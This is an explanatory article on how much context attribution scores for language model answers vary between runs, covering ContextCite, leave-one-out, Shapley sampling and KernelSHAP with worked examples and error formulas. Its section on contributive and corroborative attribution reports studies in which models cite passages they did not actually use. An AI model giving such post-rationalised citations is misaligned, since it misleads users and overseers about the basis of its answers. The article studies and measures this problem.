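# Statistical reliability of context attribution scores for language model generations

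## What is a context attribution score, and what could make it vary?

Language models often answer questions from text in the prompt, such as a web page or search results. Suppose a model reads a page of twenty sentences about a bridge, and a user asks when the bridge opened. The model replies, "The bridge opened in 1931." A separate tool then analyses the reply and attributes it to sentence 7 of the page, with a score of 3.7. That number is a context attribution score. People use these scores to check a model's claims, cut irrelevant material from long prompts, and find planted instructions that have hijacked a reply. Depending on how the tool computes the score, running it again might give sentence 7 a different score or pick out a different sentence.

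*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) named the problem and introduced much of its vocabulary. A *source* is a unit of the context that receives a score, such as a word, sentence, passage or whole document. An *ablation* is a version of the prompt with some sources removed, written as a vector of ones (kept) and zeros (removed). For the bridge page, the prompt without sentence 7 is written as a vector with a zero in seventh place and ones everywhere else. An *attribution score* is the number a method gives a source for its contribution to a particular response. The *target quantity* is the value that score would take with unlimited computation, and the reported score is usually an estimate of it.

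Removing one sentence from the context can change the meaning of another that the ablation was meant to leave intact. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions John, then Charlie, then a city that "he" sometimes visits. Deleting the sentence about Charlie makes "he" refer to John.

### Holding the response fixed

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Multiplying the probabilities of a response's tokens gives the probability of the whole response. Most attribution methods rest on this number. They do not have the model answer again under each ablation. They feed the original response back in, token by token, and compute how probable it would have been:

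$$f(v) = p(R \mid C_v, Q)$$

Here $R$ is the original response, $Q$ the question and $C_v$ the context after ablation $v$. If the probability of "The bridge opened in 1931" falls sharply when certain sentences are removed, those sentences mattered. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same method and notes that, as a result, random sampling affects only the initial generation of the response, not the computation of the scores.

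The same approach works for part of a response. To score one statement, the tool computes the probability of that statement given the context, the question and everything the model wrote before it.

### ContextCite, step by step

ContextCite fits a surrogate model, meaning a simple model that predicts how ablations change the probability of the response. It works as follows.

1. Draw a number of ablations at random. Each source stays or goes on the flip of a fair coin, independently of the others.
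2. For each ablation, compute $f(v)$ and convert it to a logit, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Probabilities stop at 0 and 1, which suits a linear model badly, while logits have no limits.
3. Fit a Lasso to the results, with the ablation vectors as inputs and the logits as outputs. Lasso is linear regression with a penalty that sets many weights exactly to zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues set the penalty parameter to 0.01 throughout.
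4. Read off the weights. The weight on each source is its score.

The penalty is there because a statement usually depends on few sources. In one example, Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a context of 98 sentences. Such a context has about $3 \times 10^{29}$ possible ablations, and ContextCite used 32. Two of the sentences accounted for nearly all of the effect on the logits, which fell into four clusters according to which of the two were present. Removing both had close to the sum of their separate effects, so a linear model fits the pattern well.

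A score of 3.7 means that keeping the source raises the response's logit by about 3.7 on average, which multiplies the odds of the response by about 40. Scores are not normalized to a common scale. In Cohen-Wang and colleagues' examples, the top-scoring source sentence for one line of a news summary scored 34.3, while the one for an answer about a politician's party scored 0.0391.

The randomness enters at step 1. With 32 ablations, each sentence is present in about 16 and absent from about 16. By chance, those two groups also differ in which other sentences they contain, and the regression cannot fully separate the effects. A new random set of ablations would therefore give somewhat different scores, and the size of the difference depends on the number of ablations. ContextCite uses the same ablations for every statement in a response, so an unlucky set can affect the scores for all of them.

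ContextCite is an early method but remains a standard baseline. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) compared it with three later methods and found that it predicted the effect of random ablations best in most comparisons.

### Leave-one-out and the Shapley value

Leave-one-out is the simplest alternative. It removes one source, keeps all the others, and measures the change. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, write it on the log-probability scale:

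$$\text{LOO}_i = \log p(R \mid C, Q) - \log p(R \mid C \setminus \{s_i\}, Q)$$

Computing leave-one-out scores for $d$ sources takes $d + 1$ passes through the model, one with the full context and one with each source removed. It involves no random ablations, so each score equals its target quantity apart from rounding error. Liu and colleagues speed up the calculation by reusing stored intermediate results, which changes only the rounding, and by substituting a smaller model, which introduces an error that would recur in a repeat run. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, instead estimate all the leave-one-out values from random projections, which makes these scores random estimates too. Under a smoothness condition on the model, the number of evaluations needed for a given accuracy does not grow with the length of the prompt.

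The Shapley value comes from the theory of cooperative games. Write $u(S)$ for the logit, or any other measure of the response, when only the sources in $S$ are present. As Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, set it out, source $i$ receives

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{d} \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \binom{d-1}{|S|}^{-1} \big(u(S \cup \{i\}) - u(S)\big)$$

where $D$ is the set of all $d$ sources. In words: add the sources to an empty context in a random order, note how much $u$ changes when source $i$ arrives, and average over all orders. The scores of all the sources then add up to the difference between the full context and the empty one. An exact calculation needs all $2^d$ subsets, so in practice methods sample. Some sample random orders. KernelSHAP samples subsets and fits a weighted regression to them.

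### The same page, different targets

Suppose only two sentences on the bridge page have any effect. Sentence 7 states the opening date, and sentence 12, a photo caption, repeats it less clearly. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

| Sentences present | Probability of the response | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.018 | −4 |
| 7 only | 0.881 | 2 |
| 12 only | 0.731 | 1 |
| both | 0.924 | 2.5 |

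With these four values every method can compute its target quantity exactly, with no sampling.

| Method | Sentence 7 | Sentence 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, logit scale | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Leave-one-out, log-probability scale | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| Shapley value, logit scale | 3.75 | 2.75 |
| ContextCite, unlimited ablations | 3.71 | 2.71 |

Leave-one-out gives both sentences low scores because each can substitute for the other. The Shapley value also counts the case where a sentence is added before the other. For sentence 7, it averages the effect of being added first (6) and second (1.5). Two tools may therefore disagree about sentence 7 because they are estimating different quantities, not because of noise.

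ContextCite's scores are close to the Shapley values here only because there are two active sources. A linear fit to uniform random ablations, without a penalty, estimates the *Banzhaf value*, the average effect of adding a source over all subsets of the others, weighted equally. *Unifying and Optimizing Data Values for Selection via Sequential Decision-Making* (2025) contains a short proof. Independent coin flips make the sources uncorrelated, so each regression weight equals the average outcome with the source present minus the average with it absent. For two sources, the Banzhaf value equals the Shapley value. For more, the two generally differ, because the Shapley value gives each subset size the same total weight, while the Banzhaf value weights all subsets equally, and most of them contain about half the sources. A ContextCite score on a 98-sentence page therefore mostly measures a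 sentence's effect when about 49 of the sentences are present, while leave-one-out measures its effect when all the others are present.

The missing 0.04 comes from the Lasso penalty. If the fit runs directly on the zeros and ones with the usual scikit-learn settings, a penalty of 0.01 pulls every weight 0.04 closer to zero, however many ablations there are. This barely changes a score of 3.75, but it reduces a true effect of 0.03 to zero.

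### Reliability is not faithfulness

Reliability, which is whether a score would repeat, is different from faithfulness, which is whether the scores predict what happens when sources are removed. Cohen-Wang and colleagues measure faithfulness with fresh random ablations. For each ablation, they add up the scores of the remaining sources, and they then compute the rank correlation between these sums and the actual probabilities. For ContextCite on Llama-3-8B, Trinh and colleagues obtained correlations of 0.97 on one question-answering dataset and 0.87 on another. Small scores can still be unreliable when the correlation is this high, because a few large scores dominate the sums.

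An attribution score can be the same on every rerun and still mislead. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe a model that writes that a man was born in 1990 and then that he is 34 years old. When leave-one-out is used to score the second statement, the context sentence about his birth gets a near-zero score every time, because the model is still given its own first statement, which already contains the year. Yet the age came from that sentence by way of the first statement, and if the model had to answer afresh without the sentence, both statements could change. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) addresses this gap by tracing influence through the text the model has already generated.

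A score can also be right on average but too noisy to use. In the bridge page example, estimating the Shapley value of sentence 7 from a single random order gives either 6 or 1.5, with equal chance. These average to the exact value of 3.75, but each estimate is off by 2.25. Averaging over 100 independent random orders reduces the standard error to about 0.23.

More computation reduces the noise in the Shapley estimate but does not correct the misleading leave-one-out score. Trinh and colleagues similarly note that a method could look perfectly consistent by producing the same wrong ranking each time.

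### What caused the text and what supports it

Everything so far concerns *contributive* attribution, which identifies what caused a model to write something. A citation in a chatbot's answer is normally *corroborative*, meaning that it points to a text that supports the claim. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) introduced both terms. A source can cause a claim without supporting it, or support it without causing it. If a model misreads a sentence and writes something false, a contributive method should flag that sentence, while a search for support may find nothing. And if a model learned during training that Berlin is the capital of Germany, it can answer without using any document and then cite one that happens to agree.

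In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call the second case post-rationalisation, and found it in up to 57% of citations in their experiments. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) measured something similar by replacing a fact in the retrieved passages with a false one and asking the question again. A model that repeated the original fact must have used its memory. Across six models, this happened for 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims they could test. The rate depends heavily on the edit. For one model, it was 4.6% when they moved dates by two to five years and 16.3% when they moved them by more than a century. In the four larger models, claims from memory carried citations about as often as claims from the passages did. An automatic check of whether the passages supported the claim was no better than chance at distinguishing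 the two groups.

So a support checker can return the same result every time without indicating what the model used. Removal-based scores did only a little better in the same study. Leave-one-out distinguished the use of memory from the use of context with an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.67, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A low contributive score may mean that the source is irrelevant, or that the model could have produced the fact from memory.

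### What can vary

Random draws of ablations and numerical noise in the computation scatter the estimate around a fixed target quantity. A different response, prompt wording or model version changes the target itself, and extra computation on the original prompt cannot measure that change.

The *ablation draw* affects any method that samples subsets or orders, including ContextCite and KernelSHAP, but not exact leave-one-out. For some methods, whether the draw matters depends on the number of sources. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) scores retrieved documents with a budget of ten subsets per document, capped at the total number of subsets. This covers every subset for up to five documents, but with six or more it doesn't, so the scores depend on the draw.

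*Numerical noise* affects every method that runs the model. Computers round as they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum, and the order can depend on how many requests the hardware processes together (the batch size). On a shared service, the same prompt can get slightly different probabilities depending on other users' traffic. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. The probabilities of the top tokens varied noticeably in BF16, a common 16-bit number format, but hardly at all in 32-bit arithmetic. According to *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), serving frameworks have begun to adopt software that removes the dependence on batch size. The noise changes scores only slightly when the response is fixed, but when a method generates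 new text, it can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks, and so change the rest of the answer.

How the *sampled response* affects the scores depends on the method. If the tool holds the response fixed, the scores describe only that response, and another answer to the same question would have its own scores. Other methods generate a new answer for every subset of sources. *MaxShapley* (Patel, Zhou and Fanti, 2025) uses one of these as a reference point: the model answers from each subset, a second model grades the answers, and the grades are used to calculate exact Shapley values. This avoids error from sampling ablations, but each grade is still partly random unless both models are deterministic. The paper's own method, also called MaxShapley, skips the ablations. A model splits the existing answer into key points and rates how well each source supports each point,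 and the scores are calculated from those ratings. They therefore depend on the rating model, and they measure support rather than causation.

| Method | Ablation draw | Sampling of responses | Grading by a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact leave-one-out, fixed response | no | once, before scoring | no |
| ContextCite | yes | once, before scoring | no |
| KernelSHAP, fixed response | yes, unless it covers all subsets | once, before scoring | no |
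| Exact Shapley value on regenerated answers | no | for every subset | yes |
| MaxShapley | no | once, before scoring | yes |

The scores from every method in the table depend on the *wording* of the prompt and the *model version*. Even the format of a prompt can change how much a model relies on its context. When Abbas and colleagues raised the number of worked examples in the prompt from zero to four, the share of claims that came from memory rose from 5.4% to 12.6%.

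Trinh and colleagues tested the effect of model version by ranking the same sources before and after fine-tuning. They measured agreement with a top-weighted overlap score that equals 1 for identical rankings, and found values between 0.34 and 0.56. Ablation noise could explain part of the shift for ContextCite. It is a less likely explanation for AttriBoT, which is based on leave-one-out and draws no random ablations, but still scored only 0.34 to 0.47. The fine-tuning taught the models material that half of the sources contained, so a routine update might change the rankings less.

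## How many random ablations does a surrogate model need?

ContextCite's scores change from run to run, even though a language model on fixed hardware always gives the same probability for the same prompt and response, because each run measures a new random set of ablations. How much the scores change depends on the number of ablations, the number of sources, and how far the model's behaviour departs from a sum of each source's separate effect.

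### Why a deterministic model gives random scores

On the bridge page, keeping sentence 7 raises the logit by 6 when sentence 12 is absent, but only by 1.5 when sentence 12 is present. A linear surrogate gives sentence 7 a single weight, and its target is the average of these two effects, 3.75. Suppose a run of 32 ablations keeps sentence 12 in 20 of them, with sentence 7 present half the time in either case. The fit then weights the effect of 1.5 by 20 and the effect of 6 by 12, so sentence 7 scores 3.19. The difference from 3.75 comes only from the random draw of ablations. Sentence 12 is kept 20 or more times in about one run in nine.

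In general, the logit for an ablation $v$ splits into a linear part and a remainder:

$$g(v) = b + \sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i v_i + r(v)$$

The target quantities are the weights $w_i$ of a least-squares fit to all $2^d$ ablations. Over those ablations, the remainder $r(v)$ has mean zero and standard deviation σ, and is uncorrelated with the inclusion of any single source. On the bridge page, each of the four combinations of the two sentences differs from the linear fit by 1.125 logits, so σ = 1.125.

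*Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis* (Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) proves what the remainder contains. Any function of $d$ on/off switches is the sum of a constant, one term per switch, one per pair of switches, one per triple, and so on. The best linear fit captures the constant and the single-switch terms, so the mean squared remainder, σ², is the sum of the squared coefficients of all the other terms. The switches in the paper are training examples, but the same algebra applies to sentences in a prompt.

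So $r(v)$ is a fixed number for each ablation. It acts as noise only because the fit uses ablations chosen by coin flips. A fit to all $2^d$ ablations, each used once, would have none of this noise, however strongly the sources interact.

Drawing ablations at random with replacement is wasteful for short contexts. Five sources, for example, have only 32 possible ablations. A tool that draws 32 at random will miss about twelve of them and repeat others. Running each of the 32 once gives the exact target with the same number of ablations.

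### The standard error of a weight

A source's weight is roughly the average logit of the $n/2$ or so ablations that keep it minus the average of the $n/2$ or so that drop it. The remainder contributes a variance of about σ²/(n/2) to each average, so the difference has a variance of 4σ²/n, and

$$\text{SE}(\hat w_i) \approx \frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

This holds when $n$ is much larger than $d$. Otherwise the regression also has to separate each source from the chance imbalances in all the others, which uses up information. A better approximation for ordinary least squares is then

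$$\text{SE}(\hat w_i) \approx \frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt{n-d-2}}$$

The correction comes from the theory of normally distributed predictors, and slightly overstates the error for coin flips.

Suppose there are ten sources, two with true weights of 4 and 2 and eight with weights of zero, and σ is 1 logit. With 32 ablations, the second formula gives a standard error of 0.45, or about 0.44 for coin-flip ablations. The largest of eight independent normal errors is on average 1.42 standard errors above zero, so the highest-scoring irrelevant source is likely to score about that far above zero.

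| Ablations | Standard error | Expected largest score among the eight irrelevant sources |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.44 | 0.6 |
| 64 | 0.28 | 0.4 |
| 128 | 0.19 | 0.3 |
| 256 | 0.13 | 0.2 |

Even 32 ablations are enough to identify the two sources that matter, since the second one's effect of 2 is more than four standard errors from zero. But they are too few to measure that effect precisely. In about a third of runs, the second source's score falls outside the range from 1.6 to 2.4, which corresponds to multiplying the odds of the response by 5 to 11. Chance determines which of the eight irrelevant sources ranks third, and its score of around 0.6 can't be distinguished from that of a source with a real effect of 0.6.

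Turning the formula round gives the number of ablations for a chosen standard error $s$:

$$n \approx d + 2 + \frac{4\sigma^2}{s^2}$$

For the ten-source example, a standard error of 0.2 takes about 112 ablations and one of 0.1 takes about 412. If σ were 2, a standard error of 0.1 would take 1,612, but ten sources have only 1,024 possible ablations, so running them all would take less computation.

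### How large is the remainder?

When there are more ablations than weights, a user can estimate σ from the fit itself by dividing the sum of squared residuals by $n-d-1$ and taking the square root. Otherwise, the share of variance that a linear model explains is a useful guide to σ. If the logits have standard deviation $s_g$ across random ablations and the best linear fit explains a share $R^2$ of their variance, then $\sigma = s_g\sqrt{1-R^2}$. $R^2$ is 0.83 in the ten-source example and 0.81 on the bridge page. A linear surrogate can therefore look like a good fit and still leave a remainder of about one logit.

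In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) provide evidence that the remainder for language models is not caused by small samples. They fitted Lasso to the outputs of several models under random masking. One test used Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that draw on several documents, with contexts of 64 to 128 sentences. They used 2, 4, 6 or 8 times $d\log_2 d$ masks, where $d$ is the number of sentences (about 1,300 to 5,300 masks for 100 sentences), and measured $R^2$ on 1,000 fresh masks. As the number of masks increased, Lasso's accuracy levelled off, while that of a surrogate with interaction terms kept rising. More masks would have corrected a sampling error, so the part that Lasso could not predict must be mostly interaction. Their $R^2$ values do not convert directly into a σ for ContextCite because they measured perplexity (a transform of the response's average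 log-probability) instead of logits.

Their alternative surrogate fits a series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the last, and extracts the interactions from the trees. It predicted the outputs about 15% to 25% better than the linear approach. The aim is to reduce σ in the formula instead of raising $n$, and halving σ helps as much as quadrupling the number of ablations. However, a surrogate with interactions has many more quantities to estimate. Its predecessor, *SPEX* (2025), also needs a number of samples that grows only with the logarithm of the number of inputs, but the multiplier is large. Butler and colleagues estimate that it needs about 20,000 model calls for 100 inputs.

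The error left by a linear fit also varies from one response to another. Saunshi and colleagues, studying attribution to training examples, found that linear fits were good where the network was confidently right or confidently wrong, and worse where it was close to undecided. If the same holds for context, any single recommended number of ablations would be more than necessary for some responses and too few for others.

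### More sources than ablations

With 32 ablations and σ = 1, the least-squares formula gives a standard error of 0.63 for twenty sources and 1.4 for twenty-eight. With thirty sources, the formula divides by zero. Real contexts are often longer than this. In the five datasets for which Cohen-Wang and colleagues list context lengths, the average ranges from 32.4 sentences for news articles to 165.8 for the Wikipedia pages of TyDi QA, where the longest context has 872.

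In the Antarctica example, ContextCite had 32 logits from which to estimate 98 weights and an intercept. Infinitely many sets of weights reproduce all 32 logits perfectly, and least squares has no way to choose among them. Lasso does, because it minimises

$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(g(v_j) - b - w\cdot v_j\big)^2 + \alpha\sum_{i=1}^{d}|w_i|$$

and so prefers explanations with small total weight, which tend to use few sources. If few sources really matter, this is the right preference. For that case Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite a standard result that the necessary number of ablations grows as $k\log d$, where $k$ is the number of relevant sources. Ten times as many sentences, 980 instead of 98, would raise the requirement by only half. Twice as many relevant sentences would double it. *STRIDE* (2026), which scores training examples, has a similar bound of $k\log(d/k)$ for subsets that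 each contain only a few items, provided the subsets overlap in a suitable way.

These growth rates have unspecified constants, so they can't be used to set an ablation budget. They also don't eliminate the remainder. In the standard theory, with a well-chosen penalty, the combined error of the weights (the square root of the sum of their squared errors) is at most a constant times $\sigma\sqrt{k\log d/n}$. Halving the error still takes four times as many ablations.

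The penalty also shrinks the weights of relevant sources. In the ten-source example with 32 ablations, setting all eight irrelevant weights to zero in 95% of runs would take a penalty that pulls every weight about 1.2 closer to zero. The true 4 would come out near 2.8 and the true 2 near 0.8. ContextCite's fixed penalty of 0.01 pulls weights only 0.04 closer to zero on unscaled data. This barely changes the relevant weights, but on average it would set fewer than one of the eight irrelevant weights to zero. The right penalty depends on σ and $n$, so no single value suits all contexts and numbers of ablations. Rescaling the logits or the ablation vectors before the fit also changes the effect of a 0.01 penalty, so readers can't tell from the setting alone how much the scores have shrunk.

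Which weights are non-zero can change from run to run, even when the surrogate's predictions barely do. With only 32 coin flips per sentence, two unrelated sentences can easily be kept and removed in similar patterns. On a 98-sentence page, a typical sentence's pattern correlates by chance at nearly ±0.5 with that of some other sentence. At +0.5, the two are kept or removed together in 24 of the 32 ablations. If one of them matters, Lasso may give part of its weight to the other, and in the next run the chance correlation will be with a different sentence. Sentences that repeat the same information cause a related problem that new draws do not average away. Lasso also gives non-zero weights to at most about as many sentences as there are ablations, so at least 66 sentences on this page get exactly zero whatever their true effects. A zero or small non-zero score from one run is therefore weak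 evidence about whether a sentence had an effect.

Splitting the context into words makes it harder to fit an accurate surrogate, because there are more sources, a statement may depend on many of them, and removing one word often changes what its neighbours mean. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues scored individual words, their surrogate predicted the effects of ablations less well than it did for sentences, and they suggest that word-level scores may need more ablations.

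### What the ContextCite experiments measured

The case for using few ablations rests on two experiments by Cohen-Wang and colleagues. In the first, they took 1,000 random examples from a news summarization dataset and 1,000 from Natural Questions, a set of search queries with Wikipedia articles. Llama-3-8B answered each prompt, and they treated each sentence of its answer as a separate statement. For each statement, they fitted one surrogate with Lasso and one with ordinary least squares, at several numbers of ablations, and measured the error on ablations not used to fit either one. Lasso became accurate with far fewer ablations. This is strong evidence for Lasso over least squares at small $n$, but weaker evidence about individual weights, because held-out error combines the error of the weights with the remainder. In the ten-source example, least squares would have a held-out error of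 about 1.2 logits with 32 ablations and 1.02 with 256, and no linear surrogate can average below 1.

They also counted how many sources were relevant, to check that $k$ is small. A source counted if removing it alone changed the statement's probability by a factor of at least two. The counts were usually low, and Liu and colleagues point to similar findings for summarization and question answering. But the criterion misses sources that can substitute for each other. On the bridge page, removing sentence 7 lowers the probability from 0.924 to 0.731, and removing sentence 12 lowers it to 0.881. Neither change reaches a factor of two, so the page would have no relevant sources by this criterion, although both sentences have true weights above 2.7. The $k$ that matters for Lasso can therefore be larger than the count.

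The second experiment compared ContextCite with other methods at 32, 64, 128 and 256 ablations. It covered up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, with responses from Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. One measure was the drop in the response's log-probability after removal of the one, three or five top-scoring sources. The other was the measure of faithfulness introduced earlier, the rank correlation between summed scores and actual probabilities. Its usual name is the *linear datamodeling score*, or LDS. For scores $\tau$ and $m$ fresh random ablations,

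$$\text{LDS}(\tau) = \rho\big(\{f(v_1),\dots,f(v_m)\},\ \{\tau\cdot v_1,\dots,\tau\cdot v_m\}\big)$$

where $\tau\cdot v_j$ is the sum of the scores that remain under ablation $v_j$ and $\rho$ is Spearman's rank correlation. With 32 ablations, ContextCite matched or beat the alternatives on both measures, and larger budgets could improve it further. For two of their applications, checking a model's answers and pruning its context, Cohen-Wang and colleagues used 256.

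All these results are averages over examples, so they don't show how much the scores for a single page vary between draws of ablations. Even if every score had a large random error, the mean LDS over 1,000 pages would hardly change from one run of the experiment to the next.

The LDS is also rather insensitive to such variation. In the ten-source example, perfect weights would have an ordinary correlation of 0.91 with the logits of fresh ablations, because the rest of the variation in the logits is unpredictable. Least-squares weights would reach about 0.91 with 256 ablations and 0.87 with 32, even though their standard error is more than three times as large with 32. The LDS also doesn't detect overall shrinkage, because multiplying all the scores by the same positive number leaves their ranks unchanged. Cohen-Wang and colleagues sensibly advise users to hold out a few ablations and compute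 the LDS for their own example. This check can reveal a surrogate that fails altogether, but not noise in the smaller scores.

### Measuring the variation between draws

Later work on language models has mostly reported averages. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) again fitted surrogates with 32, 64, 128 and 256 ablations, this time on 400 examples per dataset, and averaged the results over examples and statements.

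Research on images has come closer to the missing measurement. Its standard tool is LIME, the older method that ContextCite builds on, which fits a linear surrogate to randomly altered copies of an input. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) defines consistency as the average rank correlation between the scores from every pair of runs that differ only in their random alterations. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) reports ten such runs on each of 100 images. On a scale from 0 for no agreement to 1 for complete agreement, the rankings averaged 0.889 for LIME, and 0.852 and 0.723 for two variants. These figures cover only the ten regions of each image with the largest average scores, where agreement should be easiest. They cannot be used as estimates for text, but the same design would work with ContextCite and would require ten runs per prompt.

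Repeated runs measure this error only if the ablations change between them. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) repeats one experiment with the same subsets but different random seeds for the model under study, and repeats others with different subsets used for fitting. Only the second kind of repeat reflects the random draw of subsets. The paper also uses separate subsets for choosing settings. One test on a Qwen language model used 512 subsets for fitting and 205 for choosing settings, so a budget that left out the latter would understate the total number of subsets by more than a quarter.

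### Choosing the ablations adaptively

Choosing sources by coin flip uses most of the ablation budget on sources that turn out not to matter. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (Pan, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) uses early results to guide later ablations. Its method, CAMAB, maintains a normal distribution over the possible weights. At each step it draws a set of weights from this distribution, keeps every source whose drawn weight is positive, measures the response's average log-probability per token, and updates the distribution. CAMAB therefore includes sources that look helpful more often, but still tries uncertain ones occasionally.

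The comparison with KernelSHAP used 1,000 HotpotQA examples and Llama-3.1-8B. The metric was the drop in average log-probability after removing each method's top-scoring sentences, and a larger drop means better attribution.

| Model calls | CAMAB, top 1 | KernelSHAP, top 1 | CAMAB, top 5 | KernelSHAP, top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.501 | 0.265 | 0.647 | 0.414 |
| 40 | 0.521 | 0.475 | 0.717 | 0.648 |
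| 60 | 0.526 | 0.509 | 0.733 | 0.710 |
| 100 | 0.526 | 0.520 | 0.730 | 0.747 |

The adaptive choice helps most with very few calls. By 100 calls, KernelSHAP does as well on the top sentence and better on the top five. Pan and colleagues warn that their method can converge on a wrong answer if it stops exploring too soon, and that KernelSHAP and ContextCite may do better when many calls are available.

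ContextCite did worse than CAMAB at 20, 40 and 60 calls. Pan and colleagues suggest that Lasso needs more data, but their results fit this explanation poorly. They also had the model answer again without the top-scoring sentence and measured how similar the new answer was to the old one, where lower is better. Between 20 and 60 calls, similarity fell from 0.668 to 0.527 for KernelSHAP but only from 0.605 to 0.598 for ContextCite. If too few ablations were the main problem, tripling them should have helped more. ContextCite ran on different hardware and with a different measure of the response, which may account for part of the gap.

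Adaptive sampling complicates reliability in two ways. First, the formula 2σ/√n no longer applies because each ablation depends on the results of earlier ones, so unlucky early results can affect which ablations are chosen later. Second, the ablations no longer represent all subsets equally. They concentrate on contexts that contain the apparently helpful sources, so the weights describe a source's effect alongside those sources, which is not the quantity ContextCite estimates.

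CAMAB's distribution over weights provides a measure of uncertainty, but this can't be used directly as a standard error because CAMAB fixes the noise variance at 0.01 in advance, equivalent to assuming σ = 0.1 on its scale. For a given set of ablations, the reported uncertainty would be the same whether a linear model fits the response perfectly or badly. Pan and colleagues report average performance over examples but not variation between repeated runs.

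### Learning the scores in advance

AT2, a method by Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, needs no ablations for a new prompt. It predicts a source's score from the model's attention weights, which record how strongly each attention head draws on each earlier token. It learns how much each head should count from 2,000 training examples with 32 ablations each, or 64,000 model calls. After that, scoring a new response takes less time than a single call. Its scores were about as faithful as those of surrogates fitted to each example with many ablations.

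Running the trained tool twice on the same response gives the same scores, apart from rounding. The scores still depend on which random ablations were drawn for training, because a new draw would change the coefficients of the attention heads and therefore the scores for every prompt. This error is probably small, since 64,000 ablations were used to fit roughly a thousand coefficients. The larger risk is that a formula learned across many prompts fits a particular one badly. Repeating the calculation would not reveal this, because it would return the same wrong score.

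## How much do Shapley-value scores vary between samples?

Thirty sources have about a billion subsets, too many to run the model on each one. Tools therefore estimate Shapley values from random orders of the sources or, with KernelSHAP, from random subsets, so the scores change from run to run, as ContextCite's do.

### Sampling orders

Permutation sampling follows the definition of the Shapley value but uses only $M$ random orders. For each order, the tool adds the sources one at a time, computes the response's logit after each addition, and credits the added source with the change. A source's score is the average of its credits.

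Each order requires about one model call per source. Estimates from $M$ orders are correct on average, and their standard error is $s_i/\sqrt{M}$, where $s_i$ is the standard deviation of source $i$'s credit across orders.

Suppose a user asks who was mayor when the bridge opened. Documents A and B both give the opening date, and document C lists the mayors by year. The model needs C and at least one of the other two. With them the response has a logit of 3, and without them −3. These are the credits in all six orders:

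| Order | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| C, A, B | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 1 | 1 | 4 |

Now suppose the tool samples only two of the six orders. There are 15 possible pairs.

| Pairs of orders | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 15 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
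| 4 of 15 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 of 15 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 of 15 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

No pair of orders gives the correct scores, and one pair gives the most important document a score of zero. If the orders are drawn independently, the standard error of C's score is 2.8 with one order and 0.4 with fifty. Reducing it to 0.1 would take 800 orders. But three documents have only eight subsets, so a tool that stores the result for each subset never needs more than eight model calls. Two orders can already require six.

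A general bound shows what a number of orders can guarantee. Ye and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values*, give one that, when each document is scored separately, reduces to

$$|\hat\phi_i - \phi_i| \le V\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2d/\eta)}{2M}}$$

with probability at least $1-\eta$, where $V$ is the range of a source's possible credits. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) uses 50 orders for contexts of about ten passages. At 95% probability, the bound then allows an error of about a quarter of the range, or 1.5 logits if credits run from 0 to 6. Typical errors are smaller, since the standard error with 50 orders can't exceed 7% of the range.

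The guarantee covers only the error from sampling orders. *Shapley Context Pruning* replaces the true effect of each subset with a learned approximation, and its theorem adds the approximation error to the sampling error. Sampling more orders reduces only the sampling error. *MeClear* (2026), which scores the stored memories of an AI agent, also treats the measured value of each subset as fixed when it analyses the error from sampling orders.

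### Sampling subsets with KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP relies on a different fact: the Shapley values are also the weights of a particular least-squares fit to all the subsets. The fit must match the empty and full contexts exactly. Every other subset $S$ counts with weight

$$\mu(S) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}$$

In practice, the tool runs the empty context, the full context and $n$ other subsets $S_1,\dots,S_n$, drawn with probabilities proportional to these weights. It then finds the scores that minimise

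$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Big(u(\varnothing)+\sum_{i\in S_j}\phi_i-u(S_j)\Big)^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i=1}^{d}\phi_i=u(D)-u(\varnothing)$$

KernelSHAP's weights favour very small and very large subsets. On a page of 98 sentences, about a fifth of the draws contain either a single sentence or all but one. ContextCite's coin flips would practically never produce such a subset, so the two methods test quite different prompts with the same number of draws.

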